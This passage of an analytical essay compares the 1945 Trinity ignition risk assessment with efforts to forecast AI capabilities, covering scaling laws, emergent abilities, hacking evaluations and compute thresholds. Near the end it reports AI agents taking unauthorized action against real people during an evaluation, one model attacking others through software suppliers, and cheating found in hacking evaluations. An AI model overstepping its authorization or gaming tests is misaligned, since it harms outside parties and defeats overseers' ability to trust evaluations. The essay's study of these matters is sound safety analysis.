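The most widely supported scheme in AI policy is similar. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include cases where AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". "Unexpected and harmful" is broad enough to cover an AI counterpart of atmospheric ignition, in which a system does what its developers asked and sets off something they did not know was possible.

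It would fit less well into either of the malfunctions chapter's two parts, reliability and loss of control. Reliability is how far a system functions as intended, and this system would have functioned as intended. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it except at extreme cost. That resembles a fire nobody can put out, but the discussion is about systems that undermine human oversight, not surprising effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues say that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They mention "unknown unknowns" in the chapter on managing risk but give them no category.

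Other recent schemes have the same difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says loss of control could happen by accident, through a deliberate human decision or through gradual changes across society. It therefore groups these cases by outcome rather than cause. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify AI risks, has a category that includes "a lack of systemic understanding". This is perhaps the closest match to unknown physics, but the category also includes incorrect design choices and faulty evaluation methods, which require quite different work.

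The lack of a category matters less when people choose methods based on what they need to find out. Bengio and colleagues list the safety case as one tool. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. LA-602 is close to a safety case. An organization could ask for such an argument without first deciding whether the danger was a malfunction.

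### What the label changes

The label helps decide who works on the problem. People who work on AI accidents focus on making systems robust, so that they do not fail badly in new circumstances, and interpretable, so that humans can understand their behaviour. Interpretability might uncover a hidden danger, but robustness could be useless if the system was working perfectly. Assessing the danger at Trinity required theorists who understood nitrogen, and a safety office that treated it as an ordinary accident might have assigned it to explosives engineers.

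The label also affects when people act. Much of accident policy takes effect after the first failures, when companies report incidents, courts award damages, insurers raise their prices and regulators tighten the rules. These are sensible ways to deal with most new technologies, including many whose makers do not fully understand them, but they cannot help if nobody survives the first failure.

Keeping the word "accident" and singling out the cases where a plausible first failure would leave nobody able to correct it is more useful than creating a separate class called "unknown physics". In those cases, somebody has to make the argument for safety before the first use, whether the danger comes from nitrogen igniting or from a faulty chip. A separate class would work poorly because every new experiment involves something unknown, so anyone who wanted to stop one could claim that it belonged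 there.

That rule would have covered Trinity, since Teller had described a plausible route to disaster, but not the CFCs used in refrigerators. Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how the ozone layer forms in 1930, at about the time CFCs went on the market, and another four decades passed before chemists connected CFCs to ozone loss.

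## How small a risk is small enough, and who decided in 1945

Requiring somebody to argue for safety before a dangerous first use doesn't settle how strong the argument has to be. In a well-known story, the Manhattan Project would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above three in a million. That number comes from a single paragraph in an American Sunday newspaper supplement, but people who propose numerical risk limits for AI now cite the story as a precedent.

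### Where "three in a million" comes from

*The American Weekly* published Pearl Buck's interview with Compton on 8 March 1959. In the passage that Inside Science reprints, Compton says he would not have gone on if calculation had put the chance of vaporizing the Earth above "approximately three in one million". Buck adds that the calculated figure was "slightly less", so the project continued. Three in a million was therefore Compton's threshold for stopping and, by Buck's account, also close to the estimated risk. Later writers often reported only the estimate. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

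The estimate has no visible basis. LA-602 and Hawkins's summary of the wartime work both give a ratio of energy lost to energy gained. Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that nobody could derive a probability of disaster from anything in LA-602.

The threshold is more plausible, although Compton had described a stricter one three years earlier in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) repeats the passage from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Compton recalled deciding that the bombs must never be made without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The passage contains no number. Taken literally, it forbids any risk, and no physicist could have guaranteed that there was none. Perhaps Buck asked Compton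 how small a chance would have satisfied him, and he named one.

Buck may also have misunderstood Compton. Her direct quotations closely follow his memoir, but she gives the number in her own words. Kent still thinks Compton said it, because Compton apparently never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with everybody's future. In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". In 1976 Bethe had blamed Buck instead. Compton may have named this threshold in 1959, seventeen years after his talk with Oppenheimer, but there is no sign that anybody applied it in 1945.

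### Dudley, Bethe and the *Bulletin*

Kent found no sign that the figure troubled readers in 1959. H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1975. He described an accidental chain reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core. He treated three in a million as the risk the wartime physicists had calculated.

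Bethe replied in June 1976 that ignition was impossible, so there had never been a three-in-a-million chance of it. If he was right, it made no sense to ask whether that risk had been acceptable. He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war, but thought there were enough good reasons against it without adding a false one. Dudley accepted some of the criticism, then suggested other ways a runaway reaction might start, including hydrogen fusing with hydrogen in the sea. The journal's editor, Bernard Feld, replied that hydrogen fuses in this way only at temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

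Meanwhile the government had asked the Livermore weapons laboratory for its opinion. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) reported new computer calculations that, like those in LA-602, used assumptions that overstated the danger. Livermore's physicists simulated a 375-megaton bomb exploding in air, with a nitrogen cross section five times the geometric one at energies above the Coulomb barrier. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. A simulated 500-megaton explosion in a sea with more than 100 times the real share of deuterium gained 0.006 per cent. Burning did not spread even through pure heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium.

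These results would have answered Dudley better than Bethe's assurance did, but Batzel, the laboratory's director, sent them to an official in Washington in a letter that Inside Science describes as classified. Readers of the *Bulletin* had no published calculation until Weaver and Wood's in 1979. However, Batzel's references give 2 February 1973 as the date the government declassified both LA-602 and Breit's review. He wrote less than three years after that, so his date is more reliable than the 1979 date that some historians give. Dudley could therefore have asked for both documents before he published.

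### What three in a million would cost

Suppose the project had accepted that risk. The expected loss is the probability of disaster multiplied by the number of people who would die. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that comes to about 7,000 lives. The Second World War killed more than 25,000 people a day on average, so anyone who believed the bomb would shorten the war by even one day could have called the risk worth taking.

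The acceptable risk is much smaller if future generations count. In a deliberately crude estimate, Kent assumes that ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for a hundred years, and humanity lasts for another billion years, which gives 10^17 future lives. A three-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 300 billion lives, more than twice the number of people who have ever been born. Kent suggests that readers unsure whether such lives matter ask themselves whether it would be far worse for everybody to die than for almost everybody to die. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so anyone who answers yes is giving great weight to the future.

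The result is just as sensitive to the probability. Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, told The Real News Network that three in a million came "almost out of the air". He said that Fermi worried the theorists had missed some effect, and put the chance of ignition at about 10 per cent. That probability would raise the expected loss in 1945 to 230 million lives. Ellsberg gave no source for the figure in the interview, and Bethe, who worked with Fermi, remembered Fermi's bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite as a joke. Fermi also watched the test calmly, which he probably would not have done if he thought it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

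But even a much smaller chance of an error in the argument would matter. If the wartime calculation had a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the test would have met Compton's threshold only if the chance of ignition given such a flaw was below 3 in 10,000. Bethe's comparison with the stars makes that believable, but the wartime calculation alone could not have established it.

### Kent's case for stricter limits

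Kent argues that the physicists who reviewed the RHIC collider accepted far too much risk. In the first version of their review, they wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, that limit allows an expected 600,000 deaths. The revised version's worst-case limit of 1 in 100,000 allows 60,000. Even the main limit that Dar and colleagues calculated, 2 in 100 million, allows 120.

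Kent stresses that these are upper limits and the true risk may well be zero. But anyone who finds a limit reassuring by itself should be willing to go ahead even if the risk really were that high. He thinks politicians would never have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives, because societies usually prefer to avoid gambles and consider many deaths at once at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths.

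He also guesses at how good physicists came to write "comfortable". If disaster at RHIC had been nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 10,000, they would have made only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster at RHIC but is very weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

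To find a better limit, Kent looked at rules for ordinary hazards. Britain's radiation protection board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year. The accidents it considered would typically kill fewer than ten people. If society accepts at most a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing about five people, a consistent limit for killing six billion is about one in 10^15 per year. Counting future lives lowers the limit to one in 10^22. Compton's threshold was more than a billion times higher than the 10^15 limit, though he was considering a single decision in wartime and the British rules concern routine operations.

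*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, by the law professor Eric Johnson, argues that American agencies are also stricter with others than with themselves. Environmental and food and drug regulators often act when a private company creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. The Department of Energy, which ran RHIC, judged the machine's risk itself.

### Objections to counting expected deaths

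Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN review, called it "absurd" to multiply a limit on the risk by the world's population. His objection is fair if people read the product as a forecast, since 120 expected deaths does not mean that anyone is likely to die. But the product is meant for comparing risky choices, and Kent is right that such a comparison has to include the size of the loss as well as its probability.

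Kent's limits also leave out the benefits. He partly accepts this objection, because a collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a risk of one in 10^15. At Trinity the expected benefit was an earlier end to the war. But the reviewers had claimed that the risk was negligible, and benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible.

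Several people at CERN and Brookhaven favoured an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend it by saying that everyone dies eventually. People may also learn to deflect asteroids.

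The most serious difficulty with Kent's limits is that nobody could show that an experiment met them, because the chance of a flaw in the safety argument would be far larger than one in 10^15. With 10^17 future lives at stake, a one in 10^17 chance of catastrophe counts as one expected death, and nobody can judge such small chances for any activity, including not running the experiment. Kent is cautious about the objection that strict limits would stop all progress, because people have rarely tried to meet them. He thinks more theory and some trial experiments could have greatly lowered the upper bound on the risk at RHIC. His limits are more useful as a reason to do that work than as a test an experiment can pass.

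### Who approved the Trinity test

In 1987 an Energy Department official assured Congress that President Roosevelt, who died three months before the Trinity test, had approved it. The department asked one of its historians, Roger Anders, to investigate. In *The President and the Atomic Bomb* (1988), he traced the approval to two White House meetings.

On 30 December 1944, Roosevelt approved a progress report, by then almost five months old, in which Groves wrote that a full-scale test would "probably be desirable". The meeting lasted little more than half an hour and began with a discussion of a leak of atomic information to France. Anders doubts that anyone mentioned the test. On 25 April 1945, Groves and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed Harry Truman, who had been president for less than two weeks. Truman read a memorandum that predicted a test in July, asked questions and did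 not object. Groves later described Truman's role as "noninterference". Anders concludes that both presidents approved the test as a minor matter among larger ones, and he mentions no discussion of the risk to the atmosphere at either meeting.

This fits a claim in Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*. A reader's comment on Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, summarizes the claim as saying there is no evidence that the scientists ever told the civilian authorities about the danger of ignition. The lack of evidence means less here than it would for most government projects, because Groves gave many instructions orally and had no staff to record decisions. The claim is also too broad if "civilian authorities" includes science administrators. Conant was a civilian on the project's top policy committee, and after the test he wrote that ignition had been "once discussed as a possibility". But no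 known record shows that Roosevelt, Truman, Stimson or Congress heard of it.

Compton, who supposedly set the threshold, was not in charge of the test. By 1945 Los Alamos answered to Groves. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and that this was why the fear stayed in Compton's mind. If this is correct, Compton, who had insisted on a firm and reliable conclusion, had to take other people's word for it. There is no record of anyone deciding that the remaining risk was acceptable. The theorists believed there was no risk, so they may never have thought a politician had anything to decide.

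Ellsberg calls the decision to go ahead "outrageous". He points out that Germany had surrendered in May and that the project could have developed the bomb without testing it. His first point is strong, since fear of a German bomb had been the best excuse for taking risks. The second is weaker, because cancelling the test would have removed the danger only if nobody then used a bomb. Even without the test, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, which had a different and untested design, would have heated the air.

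### What Hitler heard

Albert Speer wrote in his memoir *Inside the Third Reich* that in 1942 he asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and Heisenberg gave no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth under his rule might become "a glowing star", and sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

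Ellsberg says this was one factor in Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb, and the commenter on Wellerstein's blog goes further, saying that Hitler "said no to the bomb" after German scientists raised the danger with him. The evidence for this contrast with the Americans is poor. Speer published his account almost thirty years later, and Nautilus gives the simpler explanation that the German physicists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, and that the money went to rockets. Speer's question was also different from Teller's. He asked whether fission might run on without limit, which it cannot do in ordinary air or rock, and there is no sign that anyone calculated the answer for Hitler.

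### Bridgman's warning

Percy Bridgman's letter before the Crossroads tests is best known for its warning about the limits of imagination. Wellerstein thinks Bridgman was less afraid of the sea burning than of what the public would do if it learned that scientists had taken such a risk on flimsy evidence. Bridgman said there might be a "reaction against science in general" that would suppress scientific freedom and even destroy science itself.

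This is a reason for caution even when an experiment is safe, because the public has to judge scientists by the evidence they can produce. Kent makes a similar point about colliders. He writes that if physicists announce that a risk is low enough without comparing it to a limit set beforehand, people may reasonably suspect that the physicists had already decided to go ahead.

Bridgman's fear did not come true. Bethe began his *Bulletin* article that March by noting "much public discussion" of whether atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea, and no revolt against science followed. But the public did not know that the project's own physicists had asked the same question three years before Trinity, and few people can have learned this before Compton's memoir and Buck's article.

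### Secrecy and consent

Secrecy helped the analysis in some ways. It let Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admit their doubts in LA-602 without causing a panic or giving opponents something to quote. Wellerstein finds the admissions in the secret reports intellectually honest but terrifying. Still, scientists could also be candid in public, as Bethe was when he called for further study in 1946.

The same secrecy kept outsiders from checking the wartime work. A few years later, during the debate over the hydrogen bomb, Bethe and the physicist Frederick Seitz complained in Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* that this kind of secrecy made it almost impossible for people to know the full facts.

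Secrecy also removed any chance of consent. The project could not have asked the world, including Japan, for permission to test a secret weapon, but it could have told a president or a few members of Congress what the theorists had considered and why they had dismissed it. It did not even warn nearby residents about fallout, a danger it knew was real. Two Los Alamos scientists had forecast in a memorandum a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation. According to the National Security Archive, Groves agreed to radiation monitoring and an evacuation plan to avoid legal trouble, but secrecy mattered more to him, and nobody was to take protective measures unless people suffered serious injuries. *The atomic bomb* (2026) cites a 2020 investigation by the National Cancer Institute, which estimated that the test probably caused several hundred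 additional cancers, mostly of the thyroid.

Johnson would let American courts review such decisions before an experiment begins. The government is currently immune from most lawsuits, and the main exception offers only money after the harm is done, which would be useless if the experiment destroyed the world. He argues that agencies are poor judges of their own projects and that judges with no stake in the research may do better. Judges would struggle with the physics, though, and no court could have reviewed the Trinity test, because it was secret. Kent's simpler proposal is to agree on acceptable limits in advance, start the research long before the experiment, and include experts who have nothing to gain from it.

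## Whether AI capabilities can be predicted before a model is trained

Agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance is useful only if someone can also estimate the risk in advance. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could estimate the risk of igniting the atmosphere because they had a short list of reactions to consider, the forces involved were well understood, they had a single ratio to calculate, and they could assume a worst case for anything nobody had measured.

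The companies that build large AI models have little of this. They know the training procedure exactly and can inspect every number in the finished model, but nobody can derive from those numbers what the model will be able to do. No list of possible abilities is complete, and whether an ability is dangerous depends partly on who uses it and how well others have protected themselves. Developers also have no useful worst case, because the only safe upper limit on an untrained model's abilities is that it might be able to do anything, and nobody could approve a model on that basis. They can, however, often calculate one quantity before training.

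### What scaling laws predict

That quantity is the loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave a probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Developers average this over text the model has not seen, and a lower average means better prediction. OpenAI calls the average "log-perplexity". *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with a later fall to 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent between the first and last of these figures.

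Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use bigger models, more data and more computation, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains. These curves are called scaling laws. A common form is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N the size of the model and D the amount of text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers find the other constants by training small models. In a well-known fit from 2022, α was about 0.34, so doubling a model's size removed about a fifth of the loss that came from its limited size.

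In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. This was a calculation made in advance, but unlike LA-602, it extended a fitted curve rather than applying a theory of why the curve has that shape, and it gave a best estimate rather than a pessimistic limit.

A scaling law also holds only for one way of building and training a model. Some improvements help small models a little and large models a lot. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. Trials on small models would understate the technique's benefit in large ones.

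The scaling law also can't be used to predict when a better method will arrive. Early in 2025 Caputo, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Toby Ord, whose doubts about the ignition calculation appear above, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as good evidence that pretraining is still improving.

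### Why loss does not fix what a model can do

Loss is an average over tokens, so a model can gain a rare skill with almost no change in its loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 1 per cent probability to being certain of it. The average loss falls by ln(100)/100,000, or about 0.00005. The whole difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 0.08, so nobody would notice such a small change, even if the skill was finding security flaws.

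A model can also have a very high loss and still be very capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still write good software without using that letter.

After pretraining, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which they give it problems and reward good solutions. They measure loss before this stage, so that measurement doesn't reflect what the model learns from reinforcement learning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines many tests into an index called the AECI. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) give comparisons.

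| Models | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

The testers did not run every model under the same conditions, but a 22-point gap between two models with about the same loss is too large for that to explain. On Anthropic's index, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress at the pre-2026 rate.

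OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still thinks loss is the best measure to share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't specify which ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is slightly overstated, because OpenAI did predict GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems. But OpenAI had already chosen those problems, and smaller models could solve some of them.

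### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 researchers at Google and elsewhere described dozens of "emergent abilities", such as multi-digit arithmetic, that were absent in small models and appeared fairly suddenly in larger ones. If abilities really appeared this way, researchers could not predict them from trials on small models.

A group at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the answers were scored. If a ten-digit answer earns a mark only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit it scores 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Many of the jumps disappear when partial credit is given.

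The reply showed that some jumps in capability can be predicted by measuring the right thing beforehand. Those jumps can still be harmful, because real tasks, such as breaking into a bank's computers, often succeed only when every step does. Forecasters also have to know which skill to measure. Even that may not be enough for multiple-choice questions, because the score depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers as well as how much it gives the right one.

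### Forecasts of task performance

Later forecasters mostly stopped trying to predict abilities from loss and instead extended trends in test scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this. Some predicted a score directly from a model's training computation or release date. Others first predicted an overall measure of ability, then converted it into a score. They tested the methods on existing models, using only the earlier ones to predict the later ones' scores.

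Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* uses models' release dates to predict chess-style ratings, based on which of two models' answers people preferred, and converts the ratings into scores on practical tasks. It gives separate forecasts for models in a simple set-up and models with carefully tuned tools and instructions. For the start of 2026, it forecast scores of 54 per cent and 87 per cent respectively on a software-repair test called SWE-bench Verified. The best models scored about 81 per cent, and models in a very simple set-up scored above 70. The forecast for tuned models was therefore about 6 points too high, and the forecast for the simple set-up was more than 15 points too low. These results are respectable for forecasts made a year ahead, but the range from 54 to 87 per cent is wide enough to include most plausible guesses.

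Forecasts of hacking ability have been less accurate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The next models exceeded the revised trend too.

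Another problem with single tests is that a forecaster can extend the curve only while models score somewhere in the middle of the range. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. GPT-2 scored 32 per cent, not far above guessing, and GPT-4 scored 86. Scores then stalled near 90, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Even after a model is trained, converting one measure into another takes care. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* had to refit the relationship between the two measures because it relied on scores that Anthropic had recalculated from 11 tests instead of 25.

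### Hacking and mathematics in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their software before others had such a model. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. On the same index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

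This lead was in exploiting known flaws. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding new ones. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose to 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

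Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking was not a surprising kind of ability, since AISI had tracked hacking by AI since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But people were wrong about the timing, because if the trend had continued, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026.

Predictions about the timing were wrong again in December. AISI had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the models' safeguards switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra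 succeeded in all 11 of the attempts it finished, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

AISI clearly foresaw the kind of ability, since it had built the network to test for it. But Shanklin (2026) writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the network to go unsolved "for a lot longer". The jump from no successes to all successes is probably due partly to the scoring, as with ten-digit answers. If an attack needs 20 steps in a row, a model that completes each step 80 per cent of the time will finish about 1 per cent of attacks, and one that completes each step 99 per cent of the time will finish 82 per cent. The improvement from the same change of model looked more gradual on separate challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6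 Sol to 39 per cent for Astra, while neither model solved any challenges at the highest level.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 was a different kind of surprise. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the puzzle of making a set of true-or-false statements consistent. With n statements there are 2^n combinations to try. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could avoid such exponential growth, and many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on that assumption. Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's own refutation on 16 October without human help.

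People had foreseen that AI would prove new theorems, and developers were training models to do so, but they had not foreseen what this theorem would be. To predict in 2025 that an AI would refute the hypothesis, a forecaster would have had to know that it was false, a mathematical fact that no study of the model could have revealed. This case comes closest to the unknown physics of 1942, because the surprise was in the mathematics the model was exploring. A forecaster who knew exactly how good a model would be at research still could not predict what it would discover.

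### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Regulators have often used the amount of computation in training ("compute") to decide which models need attention, because developers can estimate it before training starts. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives new reasons to doubt this method. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous, so he has no obvious bias against using compute this way.

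According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable in the world. Outsiders had usually guessed too high, mainly because better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another reader points out that the largest models, such as Mythos, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

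The amount of uranium in a bomb was a better guide to its power than training compute is to a model's capabilities. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases a fixed amount of energy, which no design can increase. There is no known limit on how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute can be. Training compute also excludes the compute used when people run the model, and AISI found that letting models compute for longer during a test raised the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

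Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company with very little of it is unlikely to build the strongest model. Knowing how much compute companies have is more useful for identifying which of them might build a model with unexpected capabilities than for predicting what those capabilities will be.

### Trends and tests in place of calculation

There is a good case that none of this requires anything like LA-602. Individual abilities improve erratically, but broad averages rise fairly steadily. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds one break in the trend, in April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist sees the rate of progress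 double once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, with nearly linear progress before and after.

Mythos Preview also looks less unusual on a broad measure of capability. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and the model scored 5.8 points above that trend, reaching that level about five months earlier than the trend predicted. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was back within about a point of the trend.

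Progress looks steady partly because it is viewed over a long period, though. By Epoch AI's figures, the record score rose by less than two points in the 13 months after GPT-4 came out, then by 34 in the following two years. Even when average capability rises steadily, a particular ability can reach a level where its effects change abruptly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos was roughly on trend for its size, but that hacking ability had crossed a threshold and become frightening.

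Tests during training are the stronger part of the case. A developer can stop a training run at any point and examine the unfinished model, whereas the Trinity physicists could not safely test ignition on part of the atmosphere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies name dangerous abilities in advance and then test for them, for instance by checking whether a model helps novices through the steps of a simulated biological attack. If abilities grow gradually between tests, developers don't need to predict them months ahead.

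How well capabilities can be predicted depends on the tests. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic released was much better, so people who relied on the early results underestimated the released model. Testers can only look for abilities they have thought of, and many abilities develop without anyone aiming for them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater independence. AISI also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

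### Surprising capabilities and catastrophes

None of these surprises was a catastrophe. If air had been flammable, people would have discovered it through the disaster itself, but a new AI ability usually does great harm only if several other things also happen. Either someone with access to the model has to want to misuse it or the model has to act harmfully by itself, and the defences have to fail on a very large scale. GPT-6.2 Astra attacked a simulated network with no active defenders, and a set-up mistake gave it more initial access than AISI had intended. The new method for 3-SAT need not be fast in practice. An algorithm that took 2^(n/log n) steps, with the logarithm to base 2, would refute the hypothesis, but it would still need about 10^30 steps for 1,000 statements.

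These extra steps give people time to respond, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. They also mean that predicting an ability is not enough to predict a disaster, because even an expected ability can do enormous damage if it spreads before defenders are ready. Epoch AI thinks wide access to models like Mythos would force companies to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

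People have the least time to respond when a model acts before anyone has finished measuring it. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine hacking evaluation. It later investigated why one of the models involved, Mythos 5, had tried to attack others through their software suppliers.

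## Proposals for a risk calculation before stronger AI is built

Several people have asked AI companies to estimate the chance of catastrophe before building stronger AI, as the Manhattan Project's theorists did before the Trinity test. A better calculation could stop companies from building a dangerous system that they wrongly thought was safe. But if they knew the danger and were building it anyway because they feared that a rival would get there first, they would need an agreement with the rival.

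### A hidden danger or a race

In a footnote, Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in almost every field) as Type-2a, not Type-0. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

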